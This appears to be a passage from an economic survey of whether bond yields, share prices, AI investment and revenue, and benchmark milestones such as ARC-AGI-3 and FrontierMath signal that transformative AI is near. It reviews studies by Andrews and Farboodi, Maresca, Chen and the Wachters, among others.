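Greater uncertainty also lowers rates, because people save more as a precaution when they might end up poor. This can offset much of the effect of higher expected growth. If the coefficient of aversion to uneven consumption is 2, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 4% a year adds 4 percentage points to the rate. If people also become unsure about the long-run growth rate, with a typical error of 2 points either way, precautionary saving takes 2.4 points off the 30-year rate. Chow and colleagues tested a milder version by adding a 20% chance that the economy stagnates by 2053. Cotra's forecasts still raised the 30-year rate by 2.1 points, compared with about 3 without the stagnation risk. The model used by Chow and colleagues leaves out disasters that people survive but that make them much poorer, and they accept that the risk of such disasters probably lowers rates.

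The argument requires only that people save a little less when they expect a catastrophe, as the evidence from Malawi suggests they would. It doesn't require them to borrow heavily. Some people doubt that anyone would, because a sensible person might plan for surviving, the only case in which their plans matter, and would then have to repay the loan. A stronger reason for doubt is that few of the people who worry about extinction own many bonds. Most buyers of 30-year bonds are institutions such as pension funds, which have to plan for their members' retirement whatever their managers believe about AI.

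A trader who is right about extinction may also be unable to profit from it. Someone who bets against bonds makes money only when other investors change their minds, and has to cover any losses until then. If AI kills everyone before others notice the danger, the bet never pays. Chow and colleagues reply that this requires a very sudden takeoff and investors who stay unaware until the end. They add that borrowing makes sense even if rates never adjust, because the borrower can spend the money now. But that works only for people who can borrow at low rates for decades. A household that pays 10% on a personal loan cannot take advantage of a 30-year government rate of 2%, even if it is certain that extinction is coming.

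Lenders may also see government debt as safer if they expect AI to speed up growth, because faster growth would bring in more tax and make the government less likely to default or to inflate its debts away. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, by PIMCO, a large bond investor, argues that AI could lower real rates for years through precautionary saving and a better outlook for public finances, even if it eventually raises growth.

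### Who gains, and who buys the bonds

The formula assumes that everyone shares in the growth. Chow and colleagues argued that rates would rise even if only a small elite became rich, because wealthy investors have the most influence on prices. Later models contradict this because rich households save a larger share of what they gain, so an AI boom that mostly enriches them could increase the supply of savings and lower rates.

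The economist Caleb Maresca has built models that make opposite predictions about interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that AI will do the work of people and that each household will control a share of this automated labour in proportion to its wealth when the technology arrives. Households therefore compete to accumulate wealth beforehand. Capital earns rent and also gives its owner a claim on future AI labour, so households hold it even when the rent is low. A loan gives no such claim, so lenders demand much more interest. In the model, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16% before the technology arrives, compared with about 3% without this competition.

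Interest rates rise both in this model, where people save more, and in the argument of Chow and colleagues, where they save less, so data on household saving could help to distinguish the two. The 2025 result depends heavily on the rule for dividing up AI labour. If governments taxed the gains and shared them equally, or if a few companies kept them all, a household would gain nothing from being slightly richer than its neighbours when AI labour became available.

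Maresca's later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), assumes that households differ in what they own. As Andrews and Farboodi explain, AI shifts wealth towards people who hold risky assets such as shares. The people who set the price of safe bonds may own few shares and fear for their wages, so they save more. In the main version of the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, the interest rate on safe bonds falls to nearly zero, and the extra return on shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

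The disagreement is therefore largely about who buys government bonds and whether those buyers expect to gain from AI. If most of them do, the original argument is sound. If most of them expect to lose their jobs, rates could be low even though investors fully expect the transition.

### What the level can show

If the simple model is right, the size of a rise in real rates indicates how much investors' beliefs could have changed. At a real rate of 1.6%, as at the end of 2022, a promise of $1 in 30 years was worth 62 cents. At 3.19% it was worth 39 cents, or 37% less. If AI caused the whole fall, investors must now see at least an extra 37% chance that the dollar will be worthless within 30 years, through abundance or extinction. The same calculation for the ten-year bond gives 11% within ten years. If AI caused only a quarter of the rise in the 30-year rate, the extra chance over 30 years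 would be about 11%, and if public debt and the Federal Reserve caused all of the rise, it would be zero. Ageing populations still tend to lower rates and could be offsetting some of AI's effect, so 37% is not a firm upper limit.

A rise of this size is weak evidence that investors expect transformative AI, because ordinary causes can easily produce it. A ten-year real rate of 6% or more would be much stronger evidence, particularly if it appeared in several countries while inflation and central bank rates were steady. Chow and colleagues found no rate above 5% in their data on inflation-linked bonds.

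The absence of such a rise in long-term real interest rates counts against the idea that most investors expect a transition within ten years, though less than it seemed to in 2023, now that there are several models in which rates can stay low despite that expectation. It is even weaker evidence about whether a transition has begun, because bond prices can reflect only what investors know, and AI companies could automate much of their research before investors found out.

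## Bond yields around the release of new AI models

Interest rates depend on inflation, public debt and many other factors besides AI, so to separate out AI's effect, researchers can look at how bond yields move when investors get news about it. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi, economists at MIT and Cornell, studied yields around the release of major AI models. In the latest version, from July 2026, they report that long-term yields fell around these dates, mainly when a release seemed to bring good news about AI progress. If investors had only come to expect faster growth, yields should have risen.

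### Why bonds and not shares

A share price can rise because investors expect higher profits, or because they place more value on money they will receive in the future. A government bond makes fixed payments, so changes in its price mostly reflect how much investors value future money. If a chip company made large profits from AI while most people's lives hardly changed, investors would have little reason to change what they pay for a 20-year Treasury bond. Andrews and Farboodi examined whether investors expect transformative AI, which they define as AI that has a large and lasting effect on livingstandards, including through the risk of extinction. This definition requires less change than the Industrial Revolution brought.

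The study covers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four laboratories whose models most consistently ranked near the top of Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. It counts only major updates to each laboratory's main model series, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. This gives 31 releases on 30 dates, because GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on the same day.

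News can leak before a release. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had access to GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. Andrews and Farboodi therefore followed yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after it. They also tried a window of 15 trading days each way.

Yields on ordinary Treasury bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities around the release of new AI models. The fall began about 10 to 15 trading days before a release, and yields were still lower 30 trading days after it. A fall of 0.1 percentage points raises the price of a single payment due in 20 years by about 2%. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation cannot fully explain the change.

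The 2025 version used 15 release dates from five laboratories, according to an MIT Sloan article that mistakenly described the result as a fall in bond prices. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) wrote in *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* that the releases were from 2023 and 2024 and that the fifth laboratory was DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The 2026 version doubles the number of dates, leaves DeepSeek out of the main sample, and replaces simple averages with a regression that allows for overlap between the windows.

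The conclusion also changed. In the abstract of the first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi wrote that, under a simple model, the releases had led investors to "meaningfully reduce growth expectations", to see less existential risk, or both. The 2026 abstract suggests only that investors may take the possibility of transformative effects seriously.

### Chance, good news and bad news

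Many other events moved the bond market in these three years, so the falls could be a coincidence. Andrews and Farboodi checked this with a permutation test. They drew 5,000 sets of random trading days, matching the number of real releases in each calendar year, and repeated the calculation for each set. If yields fell more around the real dates than around almost all the random sets, chance is an unlikely explanation.

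The test assumes that release dates within a year are effectively random, but a laboratory may rush to release a model because a rival has just launched one. A second test, the time-shift test, keeps the actual pattern of releases and shifts the yield data backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days. It requires 199 trading days of data after the last release it includes, so it leaves out models released after 7 July 2025.

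Andrews and Farboodi also classified the releases as good or bad news about the pace of AI progress, using forecasts from the website Metaculus. More than 1,900 people there had predicted when someone would announce the first general AI system, defined by criteria that include robotic skills and an adversarial Turing test. A release counted as good news if the median predicted date moved closer in the 15 trading days on either side of it, and as bad news if the date moved further away.

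The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect on yields and the test's assumptions hold. The probabilities are adjusted for the number of different bonds that Andrews and Farboodi checked.

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 dates | 3.9% | 13.2% | 8.0% | 15.0% |
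| 17 with good news | 0.7% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| 13 with bad news | 97.6% | 74.4% | 100% | 100% |

Economists usually call a result significant if this probability is below 5%. It is below 5% in three of the four columns for good-news releases and in one for all releases together, but far above 5% in every column for bad-news releases. The evidence is much stronger for a fall in yields over the shorter window than for one that lasts six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi point out that anyone who looks at both windows and picks the better result should double the smaller probability. For the permutation test, doubling gives 7.8% for all releases and 1.4% for good-news releases.

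Over the shorter window, yields tended to fall more when the Metaculus date moved closer by a larger amount. For 20-year Treasury bonds, the rank correlation was 0.59 over this window but only 0.17 over the longer one. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly.

GPT-4 and Claude came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when frightened investors were buying Treasury bonds. Leaving out that date, or any other single date, changed the good-news result little, but leaving out certain pairs or trios of dates made it statistically insignificant. At long maturities, the result also held after controls for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. It remained significant when Andrews and Farboodi drew the comparison dates from Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions.

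The thirty release dates provide less information than thirty widely spaced dates would, because some are close together. Sixteen are in 2025, and some are only a day apart, such as the releases of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 30 January and OpenAI's o3-mini on 31 January. The windows around these two dates are almost identical, so the regression can divide the movement in yields between them only by assuming that all releases affect yields in the same way.

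Yields did not rise around bad-news releases, as they should have if good news lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news was actually weaker good news. They checked another Metaculus question, on whether human-level AI would exist before 2040, and found that the probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around good-news releases and 0.5 points around bad-news ones. Nearly all of this evidence dates from 2022 and 2023, because by autumn 2023 the forecast was above 95% and had little room to rise.

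### Why the sign is puzzling

Andrews and Farboodi used a simplified model that follows the Ramsey rule to infer beliefs about growth and extreme risks from the fall in yields. They calculated real interest rates on loans starting in ten years from inflation-linked bonds, and found that these rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points around the average release.

If the whole fall came from the risk term, investors lowered their estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. An extreme outcome means either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. If the whole fall came from growth, and aversion to uneven consumption is 2, they lowered the yearly consumption growth they expected by half as much, 0.049 percentage points. Uncertainty about growth can also reduce rates, but its effect should increase with the length of the loan. The fall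 was about the same at every length, so uncertainty seems to have contributed little.

It would be strange if better AI models made investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of the extreme outcomes associated with advanced AI. The total changes over 30 releases would be even stranger. Expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, which is most of the 2% a year that is typical of rich economies. Alternatively, the yearly probability of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 points, so investors would have had to put it at 2.93% or higher before ChatGPT appeared. A yearly probability of 2.93% adds up to a 45% chance over 20 years. Even if investors expected that risk to begin only in 2032, it would have added about two points to the 30-year real rate, which averaged 0.7% in 2022.

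A change in extreme risks cannot fully explain the changes in bond yields. An ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-linked one that mature on the same day would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in the risk of extinction should move their prices in the same proportion. Instead, long-term ordinary bonds gained value relative to inflation-linked ones, though the statistical evidence for this is moderate.

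Andrews and Farboodi call the implied changes in belief surprisingly large and some of the model's assumptions implausible. They therefore consider explanations in which yields fall even though investors expect AI to raise growth.

### Gains for wealthy savers

Maresca's 2026 model, in which AI enriches shareholders while buyers of safe bonds save more, correctly predicts that yields fall, but perhaps not by how much. Maresca describes the effect on yields as "negative and muted for all maturities", even if firms adopt AI very quickly, in the abstract reproduced by Marginal Revolution. A muted total effect is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.1 points around each of 30 releases, unless most of the falls later reversed.

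In the model in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026), AI shifts income to the rich, who save much of it, and this lowers the long-run interest rate. That rate equals impatience divided by the sum of 1 and a term that grows with capitalists' wealth. If impatience is 4% and the term rises from 1 to 3, the rate falls from 2% to 1%.

In the July 2026 revision, however, interest rates rise during the transition because firms need funds to build the new capital. The lower rate comes later, and only if firms install enough capital before investors' optimism fades. Good news about AI should therefore raise short-term real rates, even if it lowers long-term ones. But Andrews and Farboodi found that inflation-linked yields fell most at short maturities around good-news releases.

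### Safer public debt

Kung, Lustig and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026) that buyers of American government debt are, knowingly or not, betting on growth. Faster growth raises tax revenue, partly by moving people into higher tax brackets, while spending responds much less. Medicare costs depend mainly on how many people turn 65, and pensions already being paid rise with prices instead of wages. Faster growth therefore makes the bonds safer and lowers their yields.

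Kung and colleagues estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would raise the debt's market value by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, and lower yields by about 0.7 points. At that ratio, a 0.1-point fall in yields around a release implies a rise of about 0.014 points in expected growth. Thirty such releases would add about 0.4 points, which is easier to believe than a fall of 1.47. The exact size is doubtful because elsewhere in the same post they put the fall in yields at 1.01 points, not 0.7, for the same scenario.

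Investors could also be wrong to expect the money to reach them. Kung and colleagues note that the 2001 and 2003 tax cuts used up the surpluses of the late 1990s. Bove (2026) reports that economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve estimate that AI could cut American deficits by $2.2 trillion by 2036, but that the disruption it causes could cancel more than half of the savings. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, a Brookings working paper, lists possible offsets such as longer retirements, support for displaced workers and lower average tax rates as income shifts from labour to capital.

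Andrews and Farboodi looked for direct signs that investors had come to see the government as safer. The price of insurance against an American default showed no clear pattern around releases. Tax revenue backs Treasuries but not company bonds, so the gap between their yields might have widened around good-news releases, but it did not. Default insurance does not cover the risk that the government erodes its debts through inflation. Inflation-linked bonds do protect their owners against that risk, however, and their yields fell too. Safer public debt may therefore explain part of the fall in yields, but probably not all of it.

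### Open and closed models

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) compared 24 releases of closed models, which stay under their makers' control, with 23 releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. By 15 trading days after a release, 30-year Treasury yields had fallen by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points for closed models and risen by 0.11 to 0.15 points for open ones. When he pooled the two kinds, the effect was close to zero.

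Since open and closed models use similar technology, investors may be reacting to who will profit from AI or how widely it will spread. The owner of a closed model keeps more of the profits, which fits the explanations based on wealthy savers. Open models let many more firms build their own systems, and these firms may borrow to do so, which would push rates up. The explanation based on safer public debt fits less well, because faster growth should bring in more tax whichever kind of model causes it.

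Björkegren's results also cast some doubt on whether good news matters. In his sample, yields did not respond consistently to whether the Metaculus date moved closer or to how well a model performed. Closed releases that brought the date closer did seem to lower yields the most, as Andrews and Farboodi would expect, but the estimate is extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, yields still fell around good news, but the statistical support was weaker.

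In some of Björkegren's tests, the rise after open releases is hard to distinguish from the general trend, and he stresses how little data there is. He also acknowledges that the two kinds of release may have coincided with different market movements unrelated to AI.

### Reaction without a forecast

The study provides fairly good evidence that investors in long-term bonds react to news about AI, but it does not show that they expect a singularity. Investors might buy bonds because they think AI will concentrate wealth, improve the public finances or change growth by a few hundredths of a percentage point a year, none of which requires superhuman machines or accelerating growth. An investor who expects AI to matter about as much as the internet did could react the same way as one who expects an intelligence explosion.

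The method would also be poorly suited to giving a timely warning. It needs an average over many releases, because yields around any single release also reflect all the other news of those weeks.

A real transition could also push yields in either direction. Demand for investment tends to raise them, and *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026) finds that data-centre construction is already doing so, though weaker housing investment offsets it for now. Technology companies had raised $250 billion in debt markets by early June 2026, according to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026). In May, five months after the last release in the study, 30-year Treasury yields reached their highest level since 2007, and analysts partly blamed AI investment.

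## Stock prices, AI revenue and AI investment

Shareholders own part of the profits from AI, so share prices should respond to AI more directly than bond yields do. But shares in AI companies would also rise if AI were merely a good business. Two related signs in company accounts, customers' spending on AI and companies' spending on building it, have both grown very fast since 2024.

### What a share price combines

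A share's price depends on the profits that investors expect, on the yearly return they demand for waiting and taking risks (the discount rate), and on the chance that shareholders ever collect. If a company's dividends grow at a constant rate, the first two combine in a simple formula:

price = next year's dividend ÷ (discount rate − growth of dividends)

The table applies it to a share that will pay $4 next year.

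| What investors expect | Dividend growth | Discount rate | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 3% | 7% | $100 |
| Faster growth, and rates rise equally | 5% | 9% | $100 |
| Faster growth, and rates rise twice as much | 5% | 11% | $67 |
| Faster growth, and this company outgrows the rest | 7% | 9% | $200 |

In the second row, AI raises growth everywhere by 2 percentage points. Under the Ramsey rule, real interest rates also rise by 2 points if aversion to uneven consumption is 1. The two changes cancel out, so the price stays at $100 even though investors expect to be much richer. If the aversion is 2, rates rise by 4 points and the price falls by a third. Shares gain most when a company's profits grow faster than the economy, as in the last row, but no company can sustain this forever.

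Investors may also doubt that they will be paid, since extinction, confiscation or a better competitor could leave shareholders with nothing. If investors put the chance of that at 1% a year, a $100 share falls to about $78.

### An index of AI companies

One proposal is to compare the share prices of AI companies with those of other companies, for example by tracking an index of Nvidia, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft against the rest of the Nasdaq-100, a list of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange. This should remove influences that affect all shares. Speculators have a strong motive to collect scattered information about AI, including some that is hard to measure, and anyone can check the resulting prices or bet on them.

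The comparison only partly removes the effect of interest rates, because fast-growing companies earn more of their profits in the distant future. At a 9% discount rate, the AI company in the table is worth $200 and the ordinary company $100. At 10%, they are worth $133 and $80, so the ratio drops from 2 to about 1.7 even though expectations about AI have not changed.

Competition is a more serious problem, because it can pass the gains from AI to customers. Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. The companies that benefit most from AI could also change. An AI system that surpassed human engineers could design chips to rival Nvidia's, so Nvidia's shares might fall while those of companies that own chip factories rose. An index with a fixed list of members would then fall when it was supposed to rise.

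Finally, traders have little reason to bet on a singularity if they might not be able to collect or enjoy their winnings afterward. Governments could confiscate the profits of companies that had made most workers unnecessary, or AI systems could ignore human property rights. Even if shareholders were paid, the money might matter little to them if goods had become abundant.

*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives as one reason that stock prices do not show investors expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years. AGI roughly means AI that can do almost any job a person can. Stock prices are some evidence against AGI arriving that soon, but investors who did expect it might not pay much more for shares.

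### Shares as insurance

Investors might also pay high prices for AI shares as insurance against a singularity that harms them. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), by the Federal Reserve Board economist Chen, models this behavior. It assumes that ordinary investors can buy shares in listed AI companies but not in private ones, whose owners receive much of the gain.

In the main example, a singularity raises the economy's total consumption by 50% but halves the typical investor's share of it, so the investor consumes 25% less than before. Dividends from listed AI companies rise to 3.2 times their old level, and those of other companies to only 1.2 times. Because the investor is now poorer, each extra dollar is worth about three times as much to them. AI shares therefore act like fire insurance, paying the most when the investor most needs the money.

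If such a singularity has a 1% chance of happening each year and no chance of killing everyone, AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly dividend and other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, the multiples are nearly the same, at 10.4 and 9.8. AI shares can therefore cost twice as much as others, relative to dividends, when investors expect to lose from a singularity but see only about a 10% chance of one within a decade. The risk of extinction makes AI shares less valuable as insurance. If one singularity in five killed everyone, they would cost 20.5 times their yearly dividend instead of 26.5.

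Chen notes that the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. But some of this difference reflects higher earnings, and the S&P 500 also contains the largest AI companies. Investor optimism would have produced the same difference, so the difference offers little support for the insurance theory in particular.

As AI companies go public, there is a better way to test whether investors are buying AI shares as insurance. In Chen's model, most of the extra price disappears if investors can buy the private companies too. SpaceX, which is building large AI data centres, listed its shares in June 2026, and Anthropic has applied to list its own. If investors are buying insurance, these listings should make older AI shares somewhat cheaper relative to the rest of the market. Some of the extra price could remain, because many future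 winners may not exist yet.

AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline. In a preface, Chen warns of minor mathematical errors and says that one of the three propositions is wrong as written. That proposition concerns whether households would try to block AI, so it does not affect the argument about share prices.

### What spending reveals about beliefs

*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a post on LessWrong, includes continued rapid growth in data-centre spending among its signs of a short path to AGI. Such growth provides the resources for further progress and, because data centres are expensive, shows how confident the largest companies are.

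Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, try to quantify this confidence by examining capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Company forecasts and analysts' estimates add up to $755 billion for 2026, and the Wachters estimate $1,090 billion for 2027.

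Companies would lose money on this scale of building unless they expected profits to grow too. In the Wachters' model, the amount of capital that a company wants is proportional to its productivity, so a company that wants 2.7 times as much capital must believe that its productivity has risen 2.7-fold. They obtain this figure as follows:

1. A quarter of AI equipment wears out each year. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment, the five companies owned $620 billion of it.
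2. To multiply this stock by 2.7 in one year, they would first lose $155 billion to wear and then have to build about $1,200 billion.
3. Replacing a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years would cost another $1,250 billion.
4. The total is about $2,450 billion, which equals actual and expected spending from 2024 to 2027.

Almost half of this total is the estimate for 2027, for which no company has given formal guidance. But the result does not depend much on that estimate. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026, the implied rise in productivity would still be about 2.4-fold. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a higher Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion for large data-centre operators in 2027.

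The AI sector produced about 3% of output before the boom, so making it 2.7 times as large adds about 5% to GDP. The Wachters then assume a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

| Scenario | Further booms | Assumed probability | Added to GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
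| Singularity | Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Only the first scenario follows from the spending. The Wachters chose 50% because it is the greatest possible uncertainty about whether a boom will happen, so the table does not show that companies or investors see a 25% chance of a singularity. Their introduction gives a lower figure for the singularity scenario, about 40% instead of 58%. Even 58% would add an average of 8.3 percentage points a year to growth, well below the 20% a year that Nordhaus uses to date a singularity.

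Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, calls the moderate scenario the most useful for decisions. That scenario is still far more optimistic than the economist Daron Acemoglu's task-based estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years.

The calculation measures managers' beliefs, which may be wrong. The Wachters acknowledge that the spending could be a bubble. It could also be excessive even if every manager is sensible. If five companies each build enough to serve a market that only two can win, each may have made a reasonable bet, but together they have built too much. When the Wachters assume that each company expects to be the sole survivor, the implied rise in productivity ranges from 2-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. Even allowing for competition, then, the spending implies that managers expect large productivity gains, though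 competition makes it likely that some of them will be disappointed.

For the years after 2030, the Wachters use share prices. The S&P 500 cost about 94 times its yearly dividends in May 2026, a dividend yield of roughly 1%. If investors demand a real return of 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by 7% a year. A 4% yearly chance of another AI boom would be enough to produce this expected growth. But if investors demanded only 6%, the expected growth would be 5%, and a 3% chance would be enough. Companies also buy back their own shares, which raises dividends per share even if total profits don't grow. The 4% figure is therefore much less reliable than the 2.7-fold rise in productivity.

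### Spending and revenue in late 2026

Spending has kept up with the Wachters' forecast. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Meta raised the lower end of its plan by $5 billion in October, while Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity.

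The largest technology companies lost nearly $900 billion of market value after reporting their results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*. Alphabet's shares fell 13%, partly because growth in its search business had slowed. A year earlier, Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left in the third quarter after paying for their investments, but this year they were $45.2 billion short.

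Shareholders seem to have doubted that the spending would pay off. Weak demand was not the obvious cause of the fall in AI shares, because *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) describes demand for AI as strong. The fall was evidence against a transformation, even though record investment in the same week was evidence for one.

The best figures on AI revenue come from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.56 billion in the second. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) reports $1.38 billion for the third quarter of 2025.

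AI revenue is harder to dismiss than a test score because customers must think a product is worth paying for. Rapid revenue growth over several years would also suggest that each new generation of models was more useful than the last. For this reason, some forecasters use revenue to estimate when transformative AI will arrive.

But Anthropic's growth is slowing (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, more than doubled in the second, and rose 47% in the third. The doubling time implied by these growth rates lengthened from 2.3 months to 5.4 months, whereas in hyperbolic growth it would shorten. One slower quarter is not conclusive, because a shortage of computing capacity can limit sales even when demand keeps accelerating.

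Anthropic reported a net loss of about $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but it had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of only $567 million in the third. Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes coverage that attributes most of the net loss to accounting adjustments. Anthropic had issued notes that can be converted into shares. As investors' estimates of the company's value rose, the notes became more valuable, and Anthropic recorded the increase as a loss.

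Anthropic's value is less certain than its revenue. ABC Color reports press estimates of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, made before the company had set a price for its shares. These estimates do not come from the filing and may rest on unnamed sources.

Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. This is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Some of the money will go to Amazon and Google, and the Wachters cite Anthropic's orders as a reason to expect Amazon's spending to rise in 2027. Counting Anthropic's revenue, its commitments and Amazon's capital expenditure as three separate signs would therefore count some of the same expectations more than once.

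### Railways and the dot-com boom

American shares were nearly as expensive in July 2026 as at the height of the dot-com boom. The S&P 500 cost 41 times its average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years, compared with 44 times in 2000 and 33 times in 1929. Earnings were also unusually high in 2026, which they had not been before the crashes of 1929 and 2000. Investors were therefore paying a high price for profits that might be temporary.

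Runaway growth did not follow either of the earlier peaks. The Nasdaq Composite lost more than three quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, and telecommunications companies were left with far more fibre-optic cable than they could use. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of American GDP. By the Wachters' figures, spending by the five AI companies was equivalent to 1.2% of GDP in 2025 and should reach 2.4% in 2026, though some of it takes place outside the United States.

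Railways attracted even more money from British investors in the 1840s. Construction absorbed about 7% of national income in the peak year. By 1850, railway shares had lost roughly two thirds of their peak value, but the network continued to grow.

The Wachters consider American railways the closest precedent for AI. The network grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 164,000 in 1890, and did not peak until 1916, at 254,000. Railways were clearly worth building, but income per person rose only about 1.7% a year between 1850 and 1910, or 2.8-fold in total.

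In all these cases investors were right that the technology was important, and no singularity followed. A few examples cannot show exactly how often such booms happen without a singularity. But if an important new technology sets off such a boom at least half the time, the likelihood ratio of a boom is at most 2.

The return on AI investment would be a more specific sign than the amount invested. If a data centre costs $100 million and earns $15 million a year after replacing worn-out equipment, its profits can pay for growth of at most 15% a year. The Wachters assume a return of this size. AI spending is roughly doubling each year, so at that return most of the money has to come from other businesses, lenders and new shareholders, whose funds are limited. AI capital would have to earn about 100% a year to keep doubling annually from its own profits, a return that no ordinary investment boom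 has sustained.

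## Capability milestones and benchmark trends

Test results show what AI can do more directly than revenue and share prices, which show what people will pay for it. These results can signal a singularity through a capability milestone, which is a single feat, or through an upward bend in the trend across many results. Anyone can notice a milestone on the day it happens, but establishing a bend takes months of data and a choice of scale. Examples of both appeared in 2026.

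### ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games that come without instructions. Players have to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it. The non-profit ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, who were not chosen for their skill at puzzles, and people can solve all of them. When the test launched in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. Around the start of June the record was still about 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Three months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for one new model.

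The two scores come from different harnesses, which are the programs that show the game to the model and pass back its moves. The standard harness gives every company's model the same basic interface, and the model must select what to record in its visible notes. The other harness uses OpenAI's tools, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories. At the "low" reasoning-effort setting, the model scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the one using OpenAI's tools.

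ARC Prize treats the standard harness as the fair way to compare companies, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The second harness is arguably fairer for comparing AI with people, since human players keep their memories between moves. With the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

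ARC Prize called the result a step change but did not claim that Astra was AGI. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-life situations.

Scores rose almost as quickly on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The best score was about 5% when the test launched in July 2025. About 14 months later, OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the test, meaning that its score was so close to the maximum that the test could no longer measure progress. In a table from the announcement, reproduced by the software company Vellum, Astra scored 97.6%, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% and Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 73.2%.

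Steady progress can also produce sudden jumps in benchmark scores that look like an explosion in capability. If a model's odds of solving a typical problem rise tenfold every two months, its score goes from 0.5% to 5%, 33%, 83% and 98% in eight months. Most of the gain comes in the middle, when the model's ability passes the difficulty of the test.

### Why these milestones settled so little

Both tests are narrow. A computer can check the answers, and laboratories can train models on similar problems by rewarding correct answers. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual work from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two held the top places in Epoch's own ranking of AI capability.

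Flawed questions were another reason for caution. In June 2026 Epoch, which runs FrontierMath, released a new version to address errors in 42% of all its problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. The scores of 5% and 97.6% therefore come from different sets of questions. But the errors cannot account for much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been faulty and the models had been marked wrong on all of them, the early score on the sound problems would have been only about 9%.

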